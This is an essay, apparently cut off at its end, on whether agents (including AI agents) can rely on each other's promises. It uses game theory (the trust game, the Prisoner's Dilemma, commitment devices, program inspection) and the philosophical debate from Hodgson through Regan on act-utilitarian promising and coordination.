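# Mutual transparency as a basis for commitments between AI agents

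## Why an outcome-maximizer's promise is hard to rely on, and what inspection could add

Two agents are mutually transparent when each can inspect some fact about how the other decides, and both know this. Philosophers and game theorists study mutual transparency because it might give one agent a reason to rely on what another says it will do, as courts and reputations do among people. Computer scientists study it because programs, unlike people, can in principle read one another.

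Suppose agent A can clean a dataset that agent B needs. The work leaves A 1 unit worse off, and the result is worth 3 to B. In return, B promises a night of computing time, which is worth 1 to B and 3 to A. If both do their part, each gains 2. But A has to deliver first, and once B has the clean dataset, keeping its promise would only reduce its gain from 3 to 2. Assume the two will never meet again, nobody else is watching, and no court would hear the case. If B does whatever leaves it best off, it keeps the computing time and A loses 1. A can work this out beforehand, so it does not deliver, and both end with 0.

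B's promise changes none of these numbers. B would say "I will pay" whether or not it meant to, because it wants the dataset. The promise therefore gives A no evidence about whether B intends to pay.

Economists study this problem in the laboratory with the trust game, which Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use as an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Player 1 may give player 2 some money, say $10, which is tripled to $30, and player 2 may then send any amount back. The standard analysis predicts that neither player will send anything, although both would gain if player 1 sent the $10 and player 2 returned, say, $15. Human players mostly do give, in both roles. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that players may worry about meeting their partner again or about what others will think, or may simply feel that keeping everything is wrong. Each explanation depends on something in the players'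 values or surroundings that the game itself leaves out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Hobbes thought that whoever performs first in such a bargain takes a risk that reason forbids, unless they have very good grounds to expect the other side to follow. He concluded that promises resting on trust alone are not promises at all, and he looked to a sovereign who punishes those who renege. Hume considered two farmers, one of whom helps with the other's harvest this week in return for help next week. According to Liberman's *Consequentialism and Promises* (2020), his remedy was a social practice in which people who break their word lose everyone else's trust. Both remedies rely on an external penalty if B doesn't pay. In the dataset case, any penalty above 1 would be enough. It is harder to say what A can rely on when there is no such penalty.

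### The one-shot game

Now suppose A and B act at the same time, and neither sees what the other does. Each can cooperate (hand over what it has) or defect (keep it). With the same costs and values as before, this is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

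A game has the same structure whenever each player does best by defecting alone, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Ordinary exchange has this structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with a trade of caps. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would rather have both caps than either one alone. If each values the other's cap at three times their own, their gains and losses relative to not trading match the numbers in the table.

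One act *strictly dominates* another if it gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting gives A 1 more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for B. A needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion. Even learning everything about B would not change it, provided B's act stays fixed while A considers its options.

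A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. An equilibrium is stable but need not be good for the players, and here it gives each of them 0 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

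Repetition can sustain cooperation. Suppose the two players meet indefinitely, each valuing the next round at a fraction γ of the present one, and each follows the "grim trigger" rule that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − γ), while a defector gets 3 once and 0 from then on. Cooperation therefore holds up whenever γ is at least 1/3, which is not a demanding condition. But some games happen only once (nuclear war is their example), and repeated games have so many equilibria that the players may not settle on a good one. The one-shot game shows what inspection can do without repetition, so it will serve here as the *base game*, the underlying interaction before any inspection is added.

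### Outcome-maximizers, selfish and otherwise

B acts as it does in the dataset case because it is an *outcome-maximizer*, an agent that at each moment chooses the act it expects to have the best outcome by its own objective. Its *objective* is whatever it ranks outcomes by, and need not be selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between two charitable funds with no selfish motives. Each fund has a final $10,000 to allocate. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units and doesn't care about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each scores 40,000. If both clean streets, each scores 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other gives to the climate, the first scores 50,000 and the second scores 20,000.

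An *act-utilitarian* is an outcome-maximizer whose objective is the total good of everyone affected. Two act-utilitarians who agree about the facts also agree on the value of each outcome, so the table above cannot describe them. An act-utilitarian B would give A the promised computing time in return for the dataset, because B loses 1 and A gains 3. But A can rely on this only as long as keeping the promise produces the most total good. If a third agent turns up that evening who would gain 4 from the same computing time, B gives it to the newcomer despite the promise. W. D. Ross made this point in 1930 with a promise that would do 1,000 units of good if kept and 1,001 for somebody else if broken. An act-utilitarian would break it, although common-sense morality requires keeping it.

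Act-utilitarians have an answer, which Liberman sets out in detail. A promise raises expectations, and people plan around them. For example, someone who has been promised a lift to the airport does not book a taxi. Breaking a promise disappoints people, disrupts their plans and weakens a useful practice, and act-utilitarians count all of these harms. This answer is strong in ordinary life, where people already expect promises to count for something. It is weaker between strangers who know each other to be act-utilitarians, because the extra harm depends on A having expected payment, and Hodgson argued in 1967 that A would have no reason to expect it in that situation.

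### Promises, forecasts and commitments

In this section, a *promise* is a statement, made to someone who accepts it, that the speaker will do a certain thing later. A *prediction* is a belief about what an agent will do, whatever the belief is based on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) says that an actor makes a *commitment* when it binds itself to a course of action so that reneging is either impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. The commitment is *credible* when others believe that the actor will follow through.

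To tell whether B is committed to a deal or merely expected to keep it, A has to ask what B would do if breaking it became the better choice. Suppose B has promised A computing time in exchange for a dataset, and A learns that B wants to run its machines under load overnight as a test and would be glad to use A's jobs. A can now predict that B will provide the time, and the prediction may well be right. But if a paying customer appears in the afternoon, B's best choice changes and A gets nothing. If B had instead handed the computing time to a third party, who would release it to A on delivery of the dataset, the customer would make no difference, because B would no longer have the time to sell.

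The third party is a "hard" commitment device in the terminology of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), meaning that it removes options, as an invading army does by burning its boats. A "soft" device leaves the options available but changes their value, as a penalty for non-payment does. Reputation, legal contracts, delegation to a trusted party and tamper-resistant hardware can all serve as commitment devices, though each depends on some social or technical arrangement already being in place.

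B may have bound itself without A's knowledge, in which case the commitment is not credible to A, and A still refuses to deliver. A may also believe in a commitment that B never made, and lose its 1 by delivering. Inspection can help in both cases by showing A whether the commitment exists.

It is less clear whether inspection can do more than that. Dafoe and colleagues cite scholarship that traces failures of cooperation between rational agents to problems of either information or commitment, and they class the Prisoner's Dilemma as a commitment problem. Both players already know everything about the game, so better understanding alone does not help. If B is going to recalculate after delivery and keep the computing time, seeing B's reasoning perfectly would only confirm what A feared.

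A binding promise to cooperate unconditionally does not solve the base game either. If A makes one, B defects and takes 3, leaving A with −1. A *conditional commitment* works better. It is a fixed rule that makes an agent's act depend on what the counterpart's rule is or does. If A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates, B must choose between 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues note that such commitments are usually much harder to construct, probably because the agent must bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour instead of a single act.

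In a simultaneous game there is a further obstacle: A's rule has to respond to B's act before B has acted. It needs some way to find out what B is going to do. Here inspection would do more than advertise a commitment, because the commitment could not operate without it. (Programs that read each other can carry rules of this kind, and the theory of program equilibrium studies which sets of them are stable.)

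### What there is to inspect

"Seeing how B decides" could mean at least four things. A might inspect B's objective and learn that B would rather keep the computing time than hand it over. A might inspect B's beliefs, such as whether B thinks the dataset has arrived. A might inspect B's decision procedure, the rule or code B uses to choose an act based on its objective and beliefs. Or, if B is a trained model, A might inspect its internal states, meaning the learned numbers (weights) that determine how it responds and the numbers it computes during a particular run.

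If A knows B's objective but not its beliefs, A can predict little about what will happen. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that has the harmless goal of delivering a pizza but sets it down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. An observer also can't always infer B's objective from its behaviour. If B fails to pay, it may not care about paying, or it may believe it has already paid. More generally, Levine notes that without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs.

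The decision procedure matters just as much, as we can see in the base game. Suppose A faces an agent with nearly the same training, and A thinks this agent will act as A does with probability q, whichever act A chooses. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent values an act by what it should expect given that it performs that act. Cooperating is then worth 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, and defecting is worth 3(1 − q), so cooperating is better whenever q is above 2/3. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent counts only what the act causes. A's choice does not cause the other agent's choice, so A treats the probability that the other cooperates as a fixed number p. Cooperating is then worth 3p − 1 and defecting 3p, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of p.

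Against an exact copy, the evidential agent cooperates and gets 2, while the causal agent defects and gets 0. Both use the table above as their objective, and both are outcome-maximizers by the earlier definition, because "the act it expects to have the best outcome" can mean either calculation. Philosophers have disagreed about which calculation is right since Nozick's 1969 paper, as Conitzer and Oesterheld recount, so an inspector cannot work out which one B uses by assuming that B is rational. Two evidential agents with the same objective can also act differently because of their beliefs. If one puts q at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the first cooperates and the second defects, so even an inspector who had fully verified the objective could not predict the act from it alone.

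In the reverse case, the code determines what a program does and there is no objective to find. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) begins with a program called CooperateBot, which receives its opponent's source code, ignores it and returns "cooperate". Anyone who can read those few lines knows it will cooperate in every game, and looking for an objective would not improve the prediction.

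Trained models are at the other extreme, because their code mostly describes arithmetic and what they do with a given input depends on their weights. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats access to weights as the machine-learning counterpart of access to source code. Access to weights is just as complete, but much less useful to a reader. A reader can follow CooperateBot line by line. Levine writes that even the engineers who build trained models often cannot understand their reasoning except by reading the text the models produce as they work through a problem. Newer models increasingly reason without producing such text. A would have to infer such a model's objectives or beliefs from its internal states, and that inference could be wrong.

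### Why software might be different

People inspect each other too, but poorly. Levine lists tone of voice, body language and facial expression, along with costlier substitutes such as contracts, treaties and audits. Software agents can be inspected in ways that people can't. A could read the part of B's code that runs after delivery. It could also make an exact copy of B, give the copy a simulated delivery and watch whether it pays, then repeat the test with a different dataset or a tempting rival customer. Hammond and colleagues contrast this kind of inspection, which gives evidence of what an agent will do next, with monitoring and reputation, which show what it has done.

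*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes AI agents as potentially "entirely transparent to each other". Even partial access can matter. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analysed games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. They proved that if the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulating player doesn't trust the other, the option to simulate creates equilibria that are better for both. A and B are in a similar position with the dataset. The paper also identifies settings in which adding simulation leaves both players strictly worse off.

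Almost all of this is still theory. Hammond and colleagues reported in February 2025 that mutual transparency between agents had yet to find practical applications, and that nobody had studied the simulation methods with real-world strategic agents. In September 2026, Levine still described nearly all of the design space for mutually transparent programs as unexplored. Hammond and colleagues also raise the practical problem, in connection with monitoring, that whoever deploys an agent might claim to run one kind and actually run another. Reading B's code helps A only if B will be running that code when the payment is due.

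## Whether utilitarians who know each other's objective can rely on each other's words

An act-utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it does more good. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that two act-utilitarians who know this about each other could not use promises, or even tell each other things, although they want the same outcomes and neither gains by cheating the other. Philosophers disputed his argument for more than a decade, and much of the dispute concerns how far one agent can predict another from knowing only its objective.

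### Hodgson's circle

Hodgson's agents are perfectly rational act-utilitarians, and each knows this about the others. They also make no mistakes. He argues that acting on the utilitarian principle would probably turn out worse than acting on more specific moral rules, "quite independently of the misapplication of that principle" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*). Suppose one of these agents, B, has promised A to do something. The argument then runs roughly as follows.

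1. B will do the promised act only if it has the best consequences of all the acts open to B.
2. Having promised the act can make it better only by way of A's expectations. If A now counts on the act more than before, doing it has some extra value. Otherwise the promise has changed nothing.
3. So the promise gives B a reason to act only if B believes that it has raised A's expectation.
4. A knows all this. So A's expectation will rise only if A believes that the promise has given B a reason, which means believing that B believes that A's expectation has risen.
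5. B knows that too, and A knows that B knows it. However far they carry the reasoning, neither finds a reason that doesn't depend on the other already having one.
6. So A expects the act no more than before, and B has no more reason to do it.

The same argument applies to statements. Suppose B tells A when the last train leaves. A true answer does good only if A will believe it, and A has grounds to believe it only if B has a reason to answer truthfully.

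Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, reduces the circle to two conditionals. If an act by B has greater utility, A expects it, and if A expects it, it has greater utility. On Piper's reading, act-utilitarians can't begin to reason about the act, because B needs A's expectation to calculate the utility and A needs the utility to form the expectation. But both conditionals hold when A expects nothing and B has no reason to act, and also when A expects the act and B therefore has a reason to do it. Hodgson has described the first situation, a stable state in which words are useless. To show that act-utilitarians can never use words, he would also have to rule out the second.

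The circle also leaves much cooperation unaffected, because it concerns only acts whose value depends on someone expecting them. In the dataset case, two act-utilitarians would make both transfers without promising anything, since each transfer does more good than harm. Hodgson's argument casts doubt on their ability to meet at an agreed hour, divide up a job, or report a fact that only one of them has seen. Even if he is right, act-utilitarianism may still be the correct account of which acts are right, as the MIT handout points out. But it would then be better if not everyone lived by it.

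### Lewis's two buttons

David Lewis replied to Hodgson with an example in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). Two rational act-utilitarians sit in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. The outcome is good only if both press the same colour. One sends the other a message saying which button it has pressed. If Hodgson is right, the receiver has no reason to believe the message, and so the sender has no reason to make it true.

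According to the abstract listed on PhilArchive, Lewis argues that Hodgson tacitly allows his utilitarians only the premises he states in setting up the example, which describe what they want and how well they reason. But utilitarians may know other things as well. In Lewis's example, according to Piper, they know that each will be truthful whenever it is best to give the other true beliefs. This knowledge is compatible with everything Hodgson stipulated. The sender wants the receiver to press the matching button, and a true belief about the sender's button will bring that about. The receiver therefore believes the message and presses the same colour, and the sender, who foresees this, has a good utilitarian reason to tell the truth.

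We can check this by listing what each of them might do. Suppose the sender is equally likely to press either button. The table gives the chance that the two buttons match.

| | Receiver presses the colour named | Receiver presses the other colour | Receiver ignores the message and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender names the colour it pressed** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Sender names the other colour** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
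| **Sender names a colour at random** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Three cells are Nash equilibria. In the top left, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. In the centre, both understand "red" to mean green, and they do just as well. In the bottom right, which is Hodgson's society, the sender's messages are random and the receiver ignores them and guesses. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would ignore truthful messages too, and listening to random ones would not improve the receiver's guesses.

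Both agents have the same objective in all nine cells, so even perfect knowledge of that objective would not reveal which row the sender was using. Lewis's extra premise specifies which row it is. If Hodgson's claim is that known act-utilitarians *cannot* benefit from communication, then one consistent case in which they do refutes it, and the top-left cell is such a case. Lewis's example doesn't settle whether they *will* benefit.

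### Whether a slight expectation is enough

Peter Singer, in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972), and J. L. Mackie, in *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973), tried to show that utilitarian reasoning could break the deadlock more or less by itself. As Regan explains in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), both argued that if one party can affect the other's expectations even slightly, the chain of reasoning that Hodgson thought would come to nothing will amplify the effect. In the button example, the receiver does best to press red whenever it thinks red more likely than green. If the message "red" moves its estimate from 50% to 51%, it should press red every time. A sender who knows this has every reason to send "red" only after pressing red, and the receiver can work that out too. The receiver's estimate soon rises close to certainty, but the argument depends on what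 causes the first one-point increase.

One of Singer's reasons for expecting perfect act-utilitarians to tell the truth was that people mostly lie from self-interest, malice or pride, and such utilitarians would have none of these motives. The MIT handout gives the white lie ("you look lovely in that hat") as a counterexample, since benevolence can be a reason to tell one. Piper likewise thinks that benevolence gives a utilitarian plenty of reasons to deceive. Even if utilitarians had no reason to lie, that would not give them a reason to tell the truth.

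Singer's better argument is that there is usually one way for an answer to be true and many ways for it to be false. Suppose A asks B which of five buses goes to the hospital, and A is equally likely to believe or disbelieve the answer. If B names the right bus, A catches it half the time. If B names a wrong one, A catches the right bus only one time in eight, because it must disbelieve B and then pick correctly from the other four. B should therefore tell the truth, and A, knowing this, should trust B more than half the time.

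With only two buses the advantage disappears, because disbelieving a lie is then as good as believing the truth. The handout makes the same point with a yes-or-no question about a late train, and expresses doubt about Singer's suggestion that one can always reword such a question to allow more answers. Regan makes a more basic objection. Singer assumes that A will take B's answer as either true or false, but A might ignore it. If A picks a bus at random whatever B says, its chance of picking the right one is one in five whether or not B lies, so B has no reason to prefer the truth. An even chance of belief is therefore not a neutral starting point, because it requires A to treat the sounds B makes as information about buses already.

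In Mackie's example, two people are about to collide on a pavement. One calls out "Go to your left!" The other knows that the speaker wants only to get past, can think of no other reason for the shout, and moves left. Regan replies that the speaker might be making the noise because it feels pleasant in the throat, and that this would be the likelier explanation in a world where nobody had established verbal communication. He admits that he would not explain a shout from Mackie this way, but only because they live in a world where people talk.

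Mackie had described the other pedestrian as "a fellow English speaker". A hearer who knows the speaker's goal may well infer that the shout has some purpose, but needs to share the speaker's language to understand that it means *left*.

Regan concludes that these replies refute Hodgson's claim that act-utilitarians can never use agreements, but don't show that they always can. Whether an agreement works depends on facts about the parties other than their being act-utilitarians. This seems right, and it fits Lewis's diagnosis better than Singer's attempt to derive the missing expectation from utilitarian motives.

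### Gibbard's agreements and Piper's objection

Allan Gibbard discussed agreements in a 1971 dissertation and again in *Act-Utilitarian Agreements* (1978, according to his University of Michigan CV). Piper criticizes the dissertation and uses its example of two act-utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis. Each will go to the courts only if the other seems likely enough to turn up.

An example shows what "sufficiently likely" might mean. Suppose a game is worth 4 in total, one player waiting alone is worth −1, and both staying at home is worth 0. If A thinks B will come with probability p, the expected value of going is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. The expected value of staying at home is −p, since B may be left waiting. Going is better whenever p is above 1/6. If the agreement raises A's estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.9, A should now go, whereas without it A should have stayed at home. The agreement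 has changed which act is best, although neither player values keeping agreements for its own sake.

Gibbard objects that Hodgson generalises from cases where this fails to the conclusion that it never happens. On his account, p rises when it is common knowledge between the players that people in their society have kept agreements of this kind, because each then has ordinary evidence that the other will come. Act-utilitarians would then keep most of the agreements they would find it desirable to keep.

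Piper objects that Gibbard and Lewis assume the kind of practice whose possibility Hodgson questioned among agents who know each other to be act-utilitarians. Each draws a matrix with two options, adds a fact that favours one of them, and shows that the agents will coordinate on it. Gibbard's added fact is a history of kept agreements, and Lewis's is a habit of truthfulness. In Piper's view, the two-option matrix conceals this assumption. Without valid expectations, the tennis players might walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand as readily as go to the courts or home, and neither has any basis for predicting what the other will do.

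The long list of options seems to me the weaker part of this objection.

Breaking a window does harm whatever the other player does, so both players can rule it out without any expectations about each other. They can rule out most of the other options for the same reason. But cutting the list to two doesn't remove the difficulty, because agents choosing between only the red and green buttons can still end up ignoring each other's messages. The stronger part of the objection concerns where the shared evidence comes from.

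Piper's later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, reports an answer that John Rawls suggested. People who became utilitarians would remember their former society's rules of thumb, such as telling the truth and keeping promises, and could keep following them. Piper asks how they would manage this if it required an express agreement, but it may not require one. If A remembers that people used to turn up when they said they would, and believes that B remembers it too, that may be enough to put p above 1/6.

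In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of the same book, Piper argues that successful public adherence to the principle of utility presupposes regularities of conduct that the principle itself could not justify. This is true if the regularities are inherited. It is an objection to the claim that the utilitarian principle is enough by itself to run a society, but a much weaker objection to the claim that two utilitarians who share a language and a past can rely on each other's words.

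### Building trust from nothing

A society with no such inheritance is a harder case. Gibbard thought its members could create one, because they would sometimes keep an agreement in order to teach others what to expect. Hodgson had denied that people known to be act-utilitarians could teach anyone anything in this way, and his argument about punishment shows why.

Regan discusses a ruler, Rex, whom everyone knows to be an act-utilitarian. There will be ten opportunities for crime. Punishment hurts the offender, so Rex will punish only to deter later crimes. He won't punish the tenth crime, because there are no later ones to deter. Everybody knows this, so punishing the ninth can't make anyone expect punishment for the tenth, and Rex won't punish the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier crime, so Rex won't punish any of them.

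Regan found that the step from the tenth crime to the ninth tacitly assumes that seeing Rex punish the ninth would not change what people expect next. If that is true, punishment achieves nothing and an act-utilitarian is right to avoid it, but if expectations can change, the argument fails. Regan does not prove that act-utilitarians can influence expectations by what they do. He observes that people in general can, and asks why act-utilitarians should be the exception.

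Piper would answer that a kept promise does not show why it was kept. Suppose A turns up at the courts as promised, and turning up was the best thing to do anyway. B learns only that A does what is best, which B already knew, and not whether A does things *because* it promised them. This objection is fair for B's first observation but less convincing after twenty, when B has repeatedly seen A's acts match its words. B can use that pattern to predict A without knowing what explains it, and once B relies on it, keeping the next agreement has extra value on ordinary utilitarian grounds.

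Even so, nothing guarantees that the pattern will begin. Regan points out that where people generally keep agreements, each further one kept may strengthen the general expectation, but where people generally ignore them, a single one kept will probably look like an aberration and change very little. An act-utilitarian may then be right to ignore agreements along with everyone else. Norbert Hoerster suggested that one person could do more by keeping *all* their agreements. Regan replies, and Hoerster accepted, that this might build trust among people who deal with each other often but not among strangers. (Regan makes a related point with a button-pushing example of his own, in which act-utilitarians can settle on the worse of two outcomes.)

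### A promise to raise the right hand

Pruss returns to the problem in *Utilitarianism, egoism and promises* (2022), with a game much like Lewis's. Alice and Bob go into separate booths and each raise a hand, and both get something good if they raise the same one. Beforehand, they promise each other to raise their right hands. They have full shared knowledge that both are perfect utilitarians, or that both are perfect egoists. It makes no difference which, since they always get the same payoff.

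Pruss thinks the promise is "simply irrelevant". Alice should raise her right hand if Bob raises his, but this was already true before they promised anything, and the same is true of their left hands. When a reader, Isaac LaGrand, suggested that Lewis's work on conventions or Thomas Schelling's on focal points must bear on the puzzle, Pruss answered that it is hard to solve only if one restricts what counts as a reason, as utilitarians and egoists do.

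He also considered a case in which Alice and Bob are very slightly biased *against* doing what they have promised, and both know it. If they have promised to raise their right hands, they should raise their left, however small the bias is. So when the bias shrinks to zero, which is the utilitarian case, they should either still prefer the left or be neutral, but certainly not prefer the right.

One can run the same argument with a slight bias in favour of keeping promises and conclude that they should certainly not prefer the left. Together, the two versions suggest that the promise has no force of its own for a utilitarian, as Pruss says. But the pair biased against keeping promises also do very well, because they both raise their left hands and collect the prize, much like the sender and receiver for whom "red" means green. A faint tendency in either direction is enough if both know about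 it. The tendency need not be a value, since Alice might simply have noticed that people who have just said "right" to each other tend to raise their right hands. If that makes her think Bob even slightly more likely to raise his, she should raise hers, and her reason is purely utilitarian.

Pruss describes his case as one of "full transparency of behavioral tendencies", but his argument cannot allow that much transparency. If Alice knew how Bob tends to behave after a conversation like theirs, she would know which hand he was going to raise. The puzzle arises only if she knows what Bob wants and that he is rational, but not how he responds to words. Pruss recommends that perfect utilitarians hypnotise themselves into keeping promises, and he suspects that in ordinary life they free-ride on people who already keep theirs.

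### When something better turns up

So far the parties have needed words only to choose between plans that suit them both. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Mackie accepted that promising would have only a limited role in an act-utilitarian society, because promises normally help people with different purposes reach a compromise.

Piper shows that people outside such a society can have reason to doubt what a known utilitarian tells them. Suppose an act-utilitarian is open about it with a close friend who is not one. When the utilitarian gives advice, the friend has no doubt that the utilitarian wants the best outcome, but can't tell whether the advice is sincere, since the utilitarian might recommend one act in order to bring about another. The friend is most suspicious when they disagree with the advice. Piper concludes that utilitarians have to keep their convictions secret, in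 an ideal society as much as in this one. For the ideal society, that conclusion depends on Hodgson's circle. The friend's difficulty remains even if Hodgson was wrong, because knowing the utilitarian's aim gives the friend a reason to doubt what the utilitarian says.

Singer proposed treating a promise between two act-utilitarians as a sincere forecast. "I promise to do it" would mean roughly that the speaker now expects to do the act and will do it unless something else would be better, counting the effects of disappointing the listener. According to the MIT handout, this is probably less useful than ordinary promising, because the listener's expectations will be less fixed.

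In the earlier example, the night of computing time is worth 3 to A and 4 to the newcomer. Suppose that A has turned down another supplier because of B's promise, and will lose a further 0.5 if B breaks it. B now compares 3.5 with 4, and still gives the time to the newcomer. The promise gives B more reason to choose A, but only because breaking it would do A more harm, and B has already counted that harm.

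Singer would also count the damage that breaking the promise does to a valuable practice. The handout gives two reasons to think this damage is small. One broken promise does little to a whole practice, and a practice that openly permits people to break promises whenever that is best overall is not weakened when somebody does so. If A is also an act-utilitarian and has the same information, it will agree that the newcomer should have the machines. If A cares about its own jobs, it will not agree, and B's promise does not protect it.

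## Whether a shared objective secures the best joint outcome

Two agents with the same objective can still achieve less than they could have together, even though neither has a reason to cheat the other. Regan demonstrates this with Whiff and Poof, the only two agents in their moral universe. Each has a button and chooses whether to push it, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table gives the value of the resulting state of the world, which both want to be as high as possible.

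| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have been 0 instead of 6, so not pushing was his best act given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. Each has therefore done what act-utilitarianism requires, yet the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed.

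If both push, each has again done what act-utilitarianism requires, since the value would fall from 10 to 0 if either held back. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The problem is that agents can settle on the worse outcome, even though the best one is stable here, unlike mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Whiff and Poof can end up with 6 instead of 10 even when each knows what the other will do. Regan judges acts by their actual consequences, whatever the agents believe, so if Whiff knows for certain that Poof will not push, he is right to hold back too. Inspecting Poof's objective would not help Whiff. He would find the table above and learn that Poof much prefers 10 to 6, but not whether Poof will push, because that depends on what Poof expects Whiff to do.

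### Guaranteeing the best outcome and merely allowing it

Regan thinks much of the dispute about act-utilitarianism comes from confusing two questions. The first is whether a group is *guaranteed* to produce the best outcome it can if all its members satisfy the theory, meaning that they actually do what it requires. The Whiff and Poof example shows that it is not. The second is whether everyone satisfying the theory is always *compatible* with the best outcome, and it is.

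When a group produces the best outcome it can, every member satisfies act-utilitarianism. If one member, Smith, did not, he could do something with better consequences, given how everyone else is behaving. The group could then produce a better outcome, which contradicts the assumption that it was already producing the best one. But a group can fall short of its best outcome even when every member satisfies act-utilitarianism.

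Critics who call act-utilitarianism self-defeating have usually shown only that it doesn't guarantee good results, while its defenders have usually shown only that it permits them. Regan believes this difference affects many of the cases that utilitarians argue about, including voting, paying taxes and saving resources in a shortage. In one example, which he takes from Gerald Barnes, a dictator rules 1,000 people and will fall if at least 500 of them rise up at once. If fewer rise up, he survives and executes them. Anyone who tries to organise a revolt beforehand is also caught and executed. If nobody rises up, nobody could have done any good by rising up alone, so all 1,000 satisfy act-utilitarianism even though the dictator stays in power.

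### Attempts to rule out the worse result

It seems obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. Mackie relied on something like this when he argued that rational agents of goodwill, who know this about each other, will act as if they had coordinated their choices. Regan doesn't deny that they should both push, but he objects that Mackie never derives this from the act-utilitarian principle, which both agents also satisfy if neither pushes.

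Appealing to symmetry instead can lead agents to violate act-utilitarianism, as Regan shows with a different table. The symmetry argument is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one must be right for the other, and the best thing for both to do is push. In Regan's table, the value is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. By the same reasoning, both should push, for a value of 3. But either could have raised the value to 4 by holding back, so neither satisfies act-utilitarianism.

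Another suggestion is that Whiff, who knows nothing about what Poof will do, should treat Poof's choice as a coin toss. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing 3, so Whiff should push, and by the same reasoning, so should Poof. This works only because of the particular numbers. Suppose the value when Whiff pushes alone is 5 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. They end up with 5, which is worse than either equilibrium.

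A more ambitious argument relies on Whiff knowing that Poof is an act-utilitarian. If Whiff pushes, act-utilitarianism requires Poof to push, so he will. If Whiff doesn't push, Poof won't either. Whiff is therefore choosing between 10, if both push, and 6, if neither does. Regan replies that this assumes Poof *would* satisfy act-utilitarianism whatever Whiff did, whereas we know from the example at most that Poof *does* satisfy it as things are. If neither pushes, Poof satisfies it, even if he would also have sat still had Whiff pushed. Assuming more means treating Whiff's choice as determining Poof's, and since Poof can reason the same way, each choice would have to determine the other. Regan finds this "very paradoxical" for two agents who cannot affect each other.

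An agent that follows evidential decision theory needs a weaker assumption. If Whiff thinks that Poof will match either choice with probability q, pushing is worth 10q and not pushing is worth 6q. Pushing is better for any q above zero, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the base game q had to exceed 2/3. But this result depends on Whiff's decision theory, which Poof could reject while still sharing his objective.

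### Why no rule about acts alone is enough

A better theory than act-utilitarianism might remove the problem, but Regan proves that no theory can meet both of the conditions he sets if it specifies only which acts to perform. The first is that anyone who satisfies the theory produces the best consequences possible in their circumstances, including how other people are behaving. The second is that if everyone satisfies it, they together produce the best consequences that any pattern of behaviour could.

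The proof begins by supposing that such a theory, T, exists. Whatever Poof does, T must pick out at least one of Whiff's two acts, and Whiff satisfies T by doing any act T picks out.

1. Suppose Poof doesn't push. T cannot allow Whiff to push, because the result would be 0 when he could have had 6. So T allows him only to hold back.
2. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, T allows Poof only to hold back.
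3. So if neither pushes, both satisfy T.
4. The value is then 6 when 10 was possible, so T does not secure the best outcome for the group.

A theory can secure the best joint outcome by giving up individual success. If both agents follow "Always push", they produce 10, but an agent who follows it alone produces 0.

More accurate calculation would not help either. Regan imagines an infallible, effortless method for finding the act that act-utilitarianism requires, and a theory that requires everyone to use it. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, both may have applied the method correctly, since not pushing was the required act for each. To secure the best joint outcome, the theory must therefore require something more than the right act and a perfect method for finding it.

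### Co-operating with whoever else is co-operating

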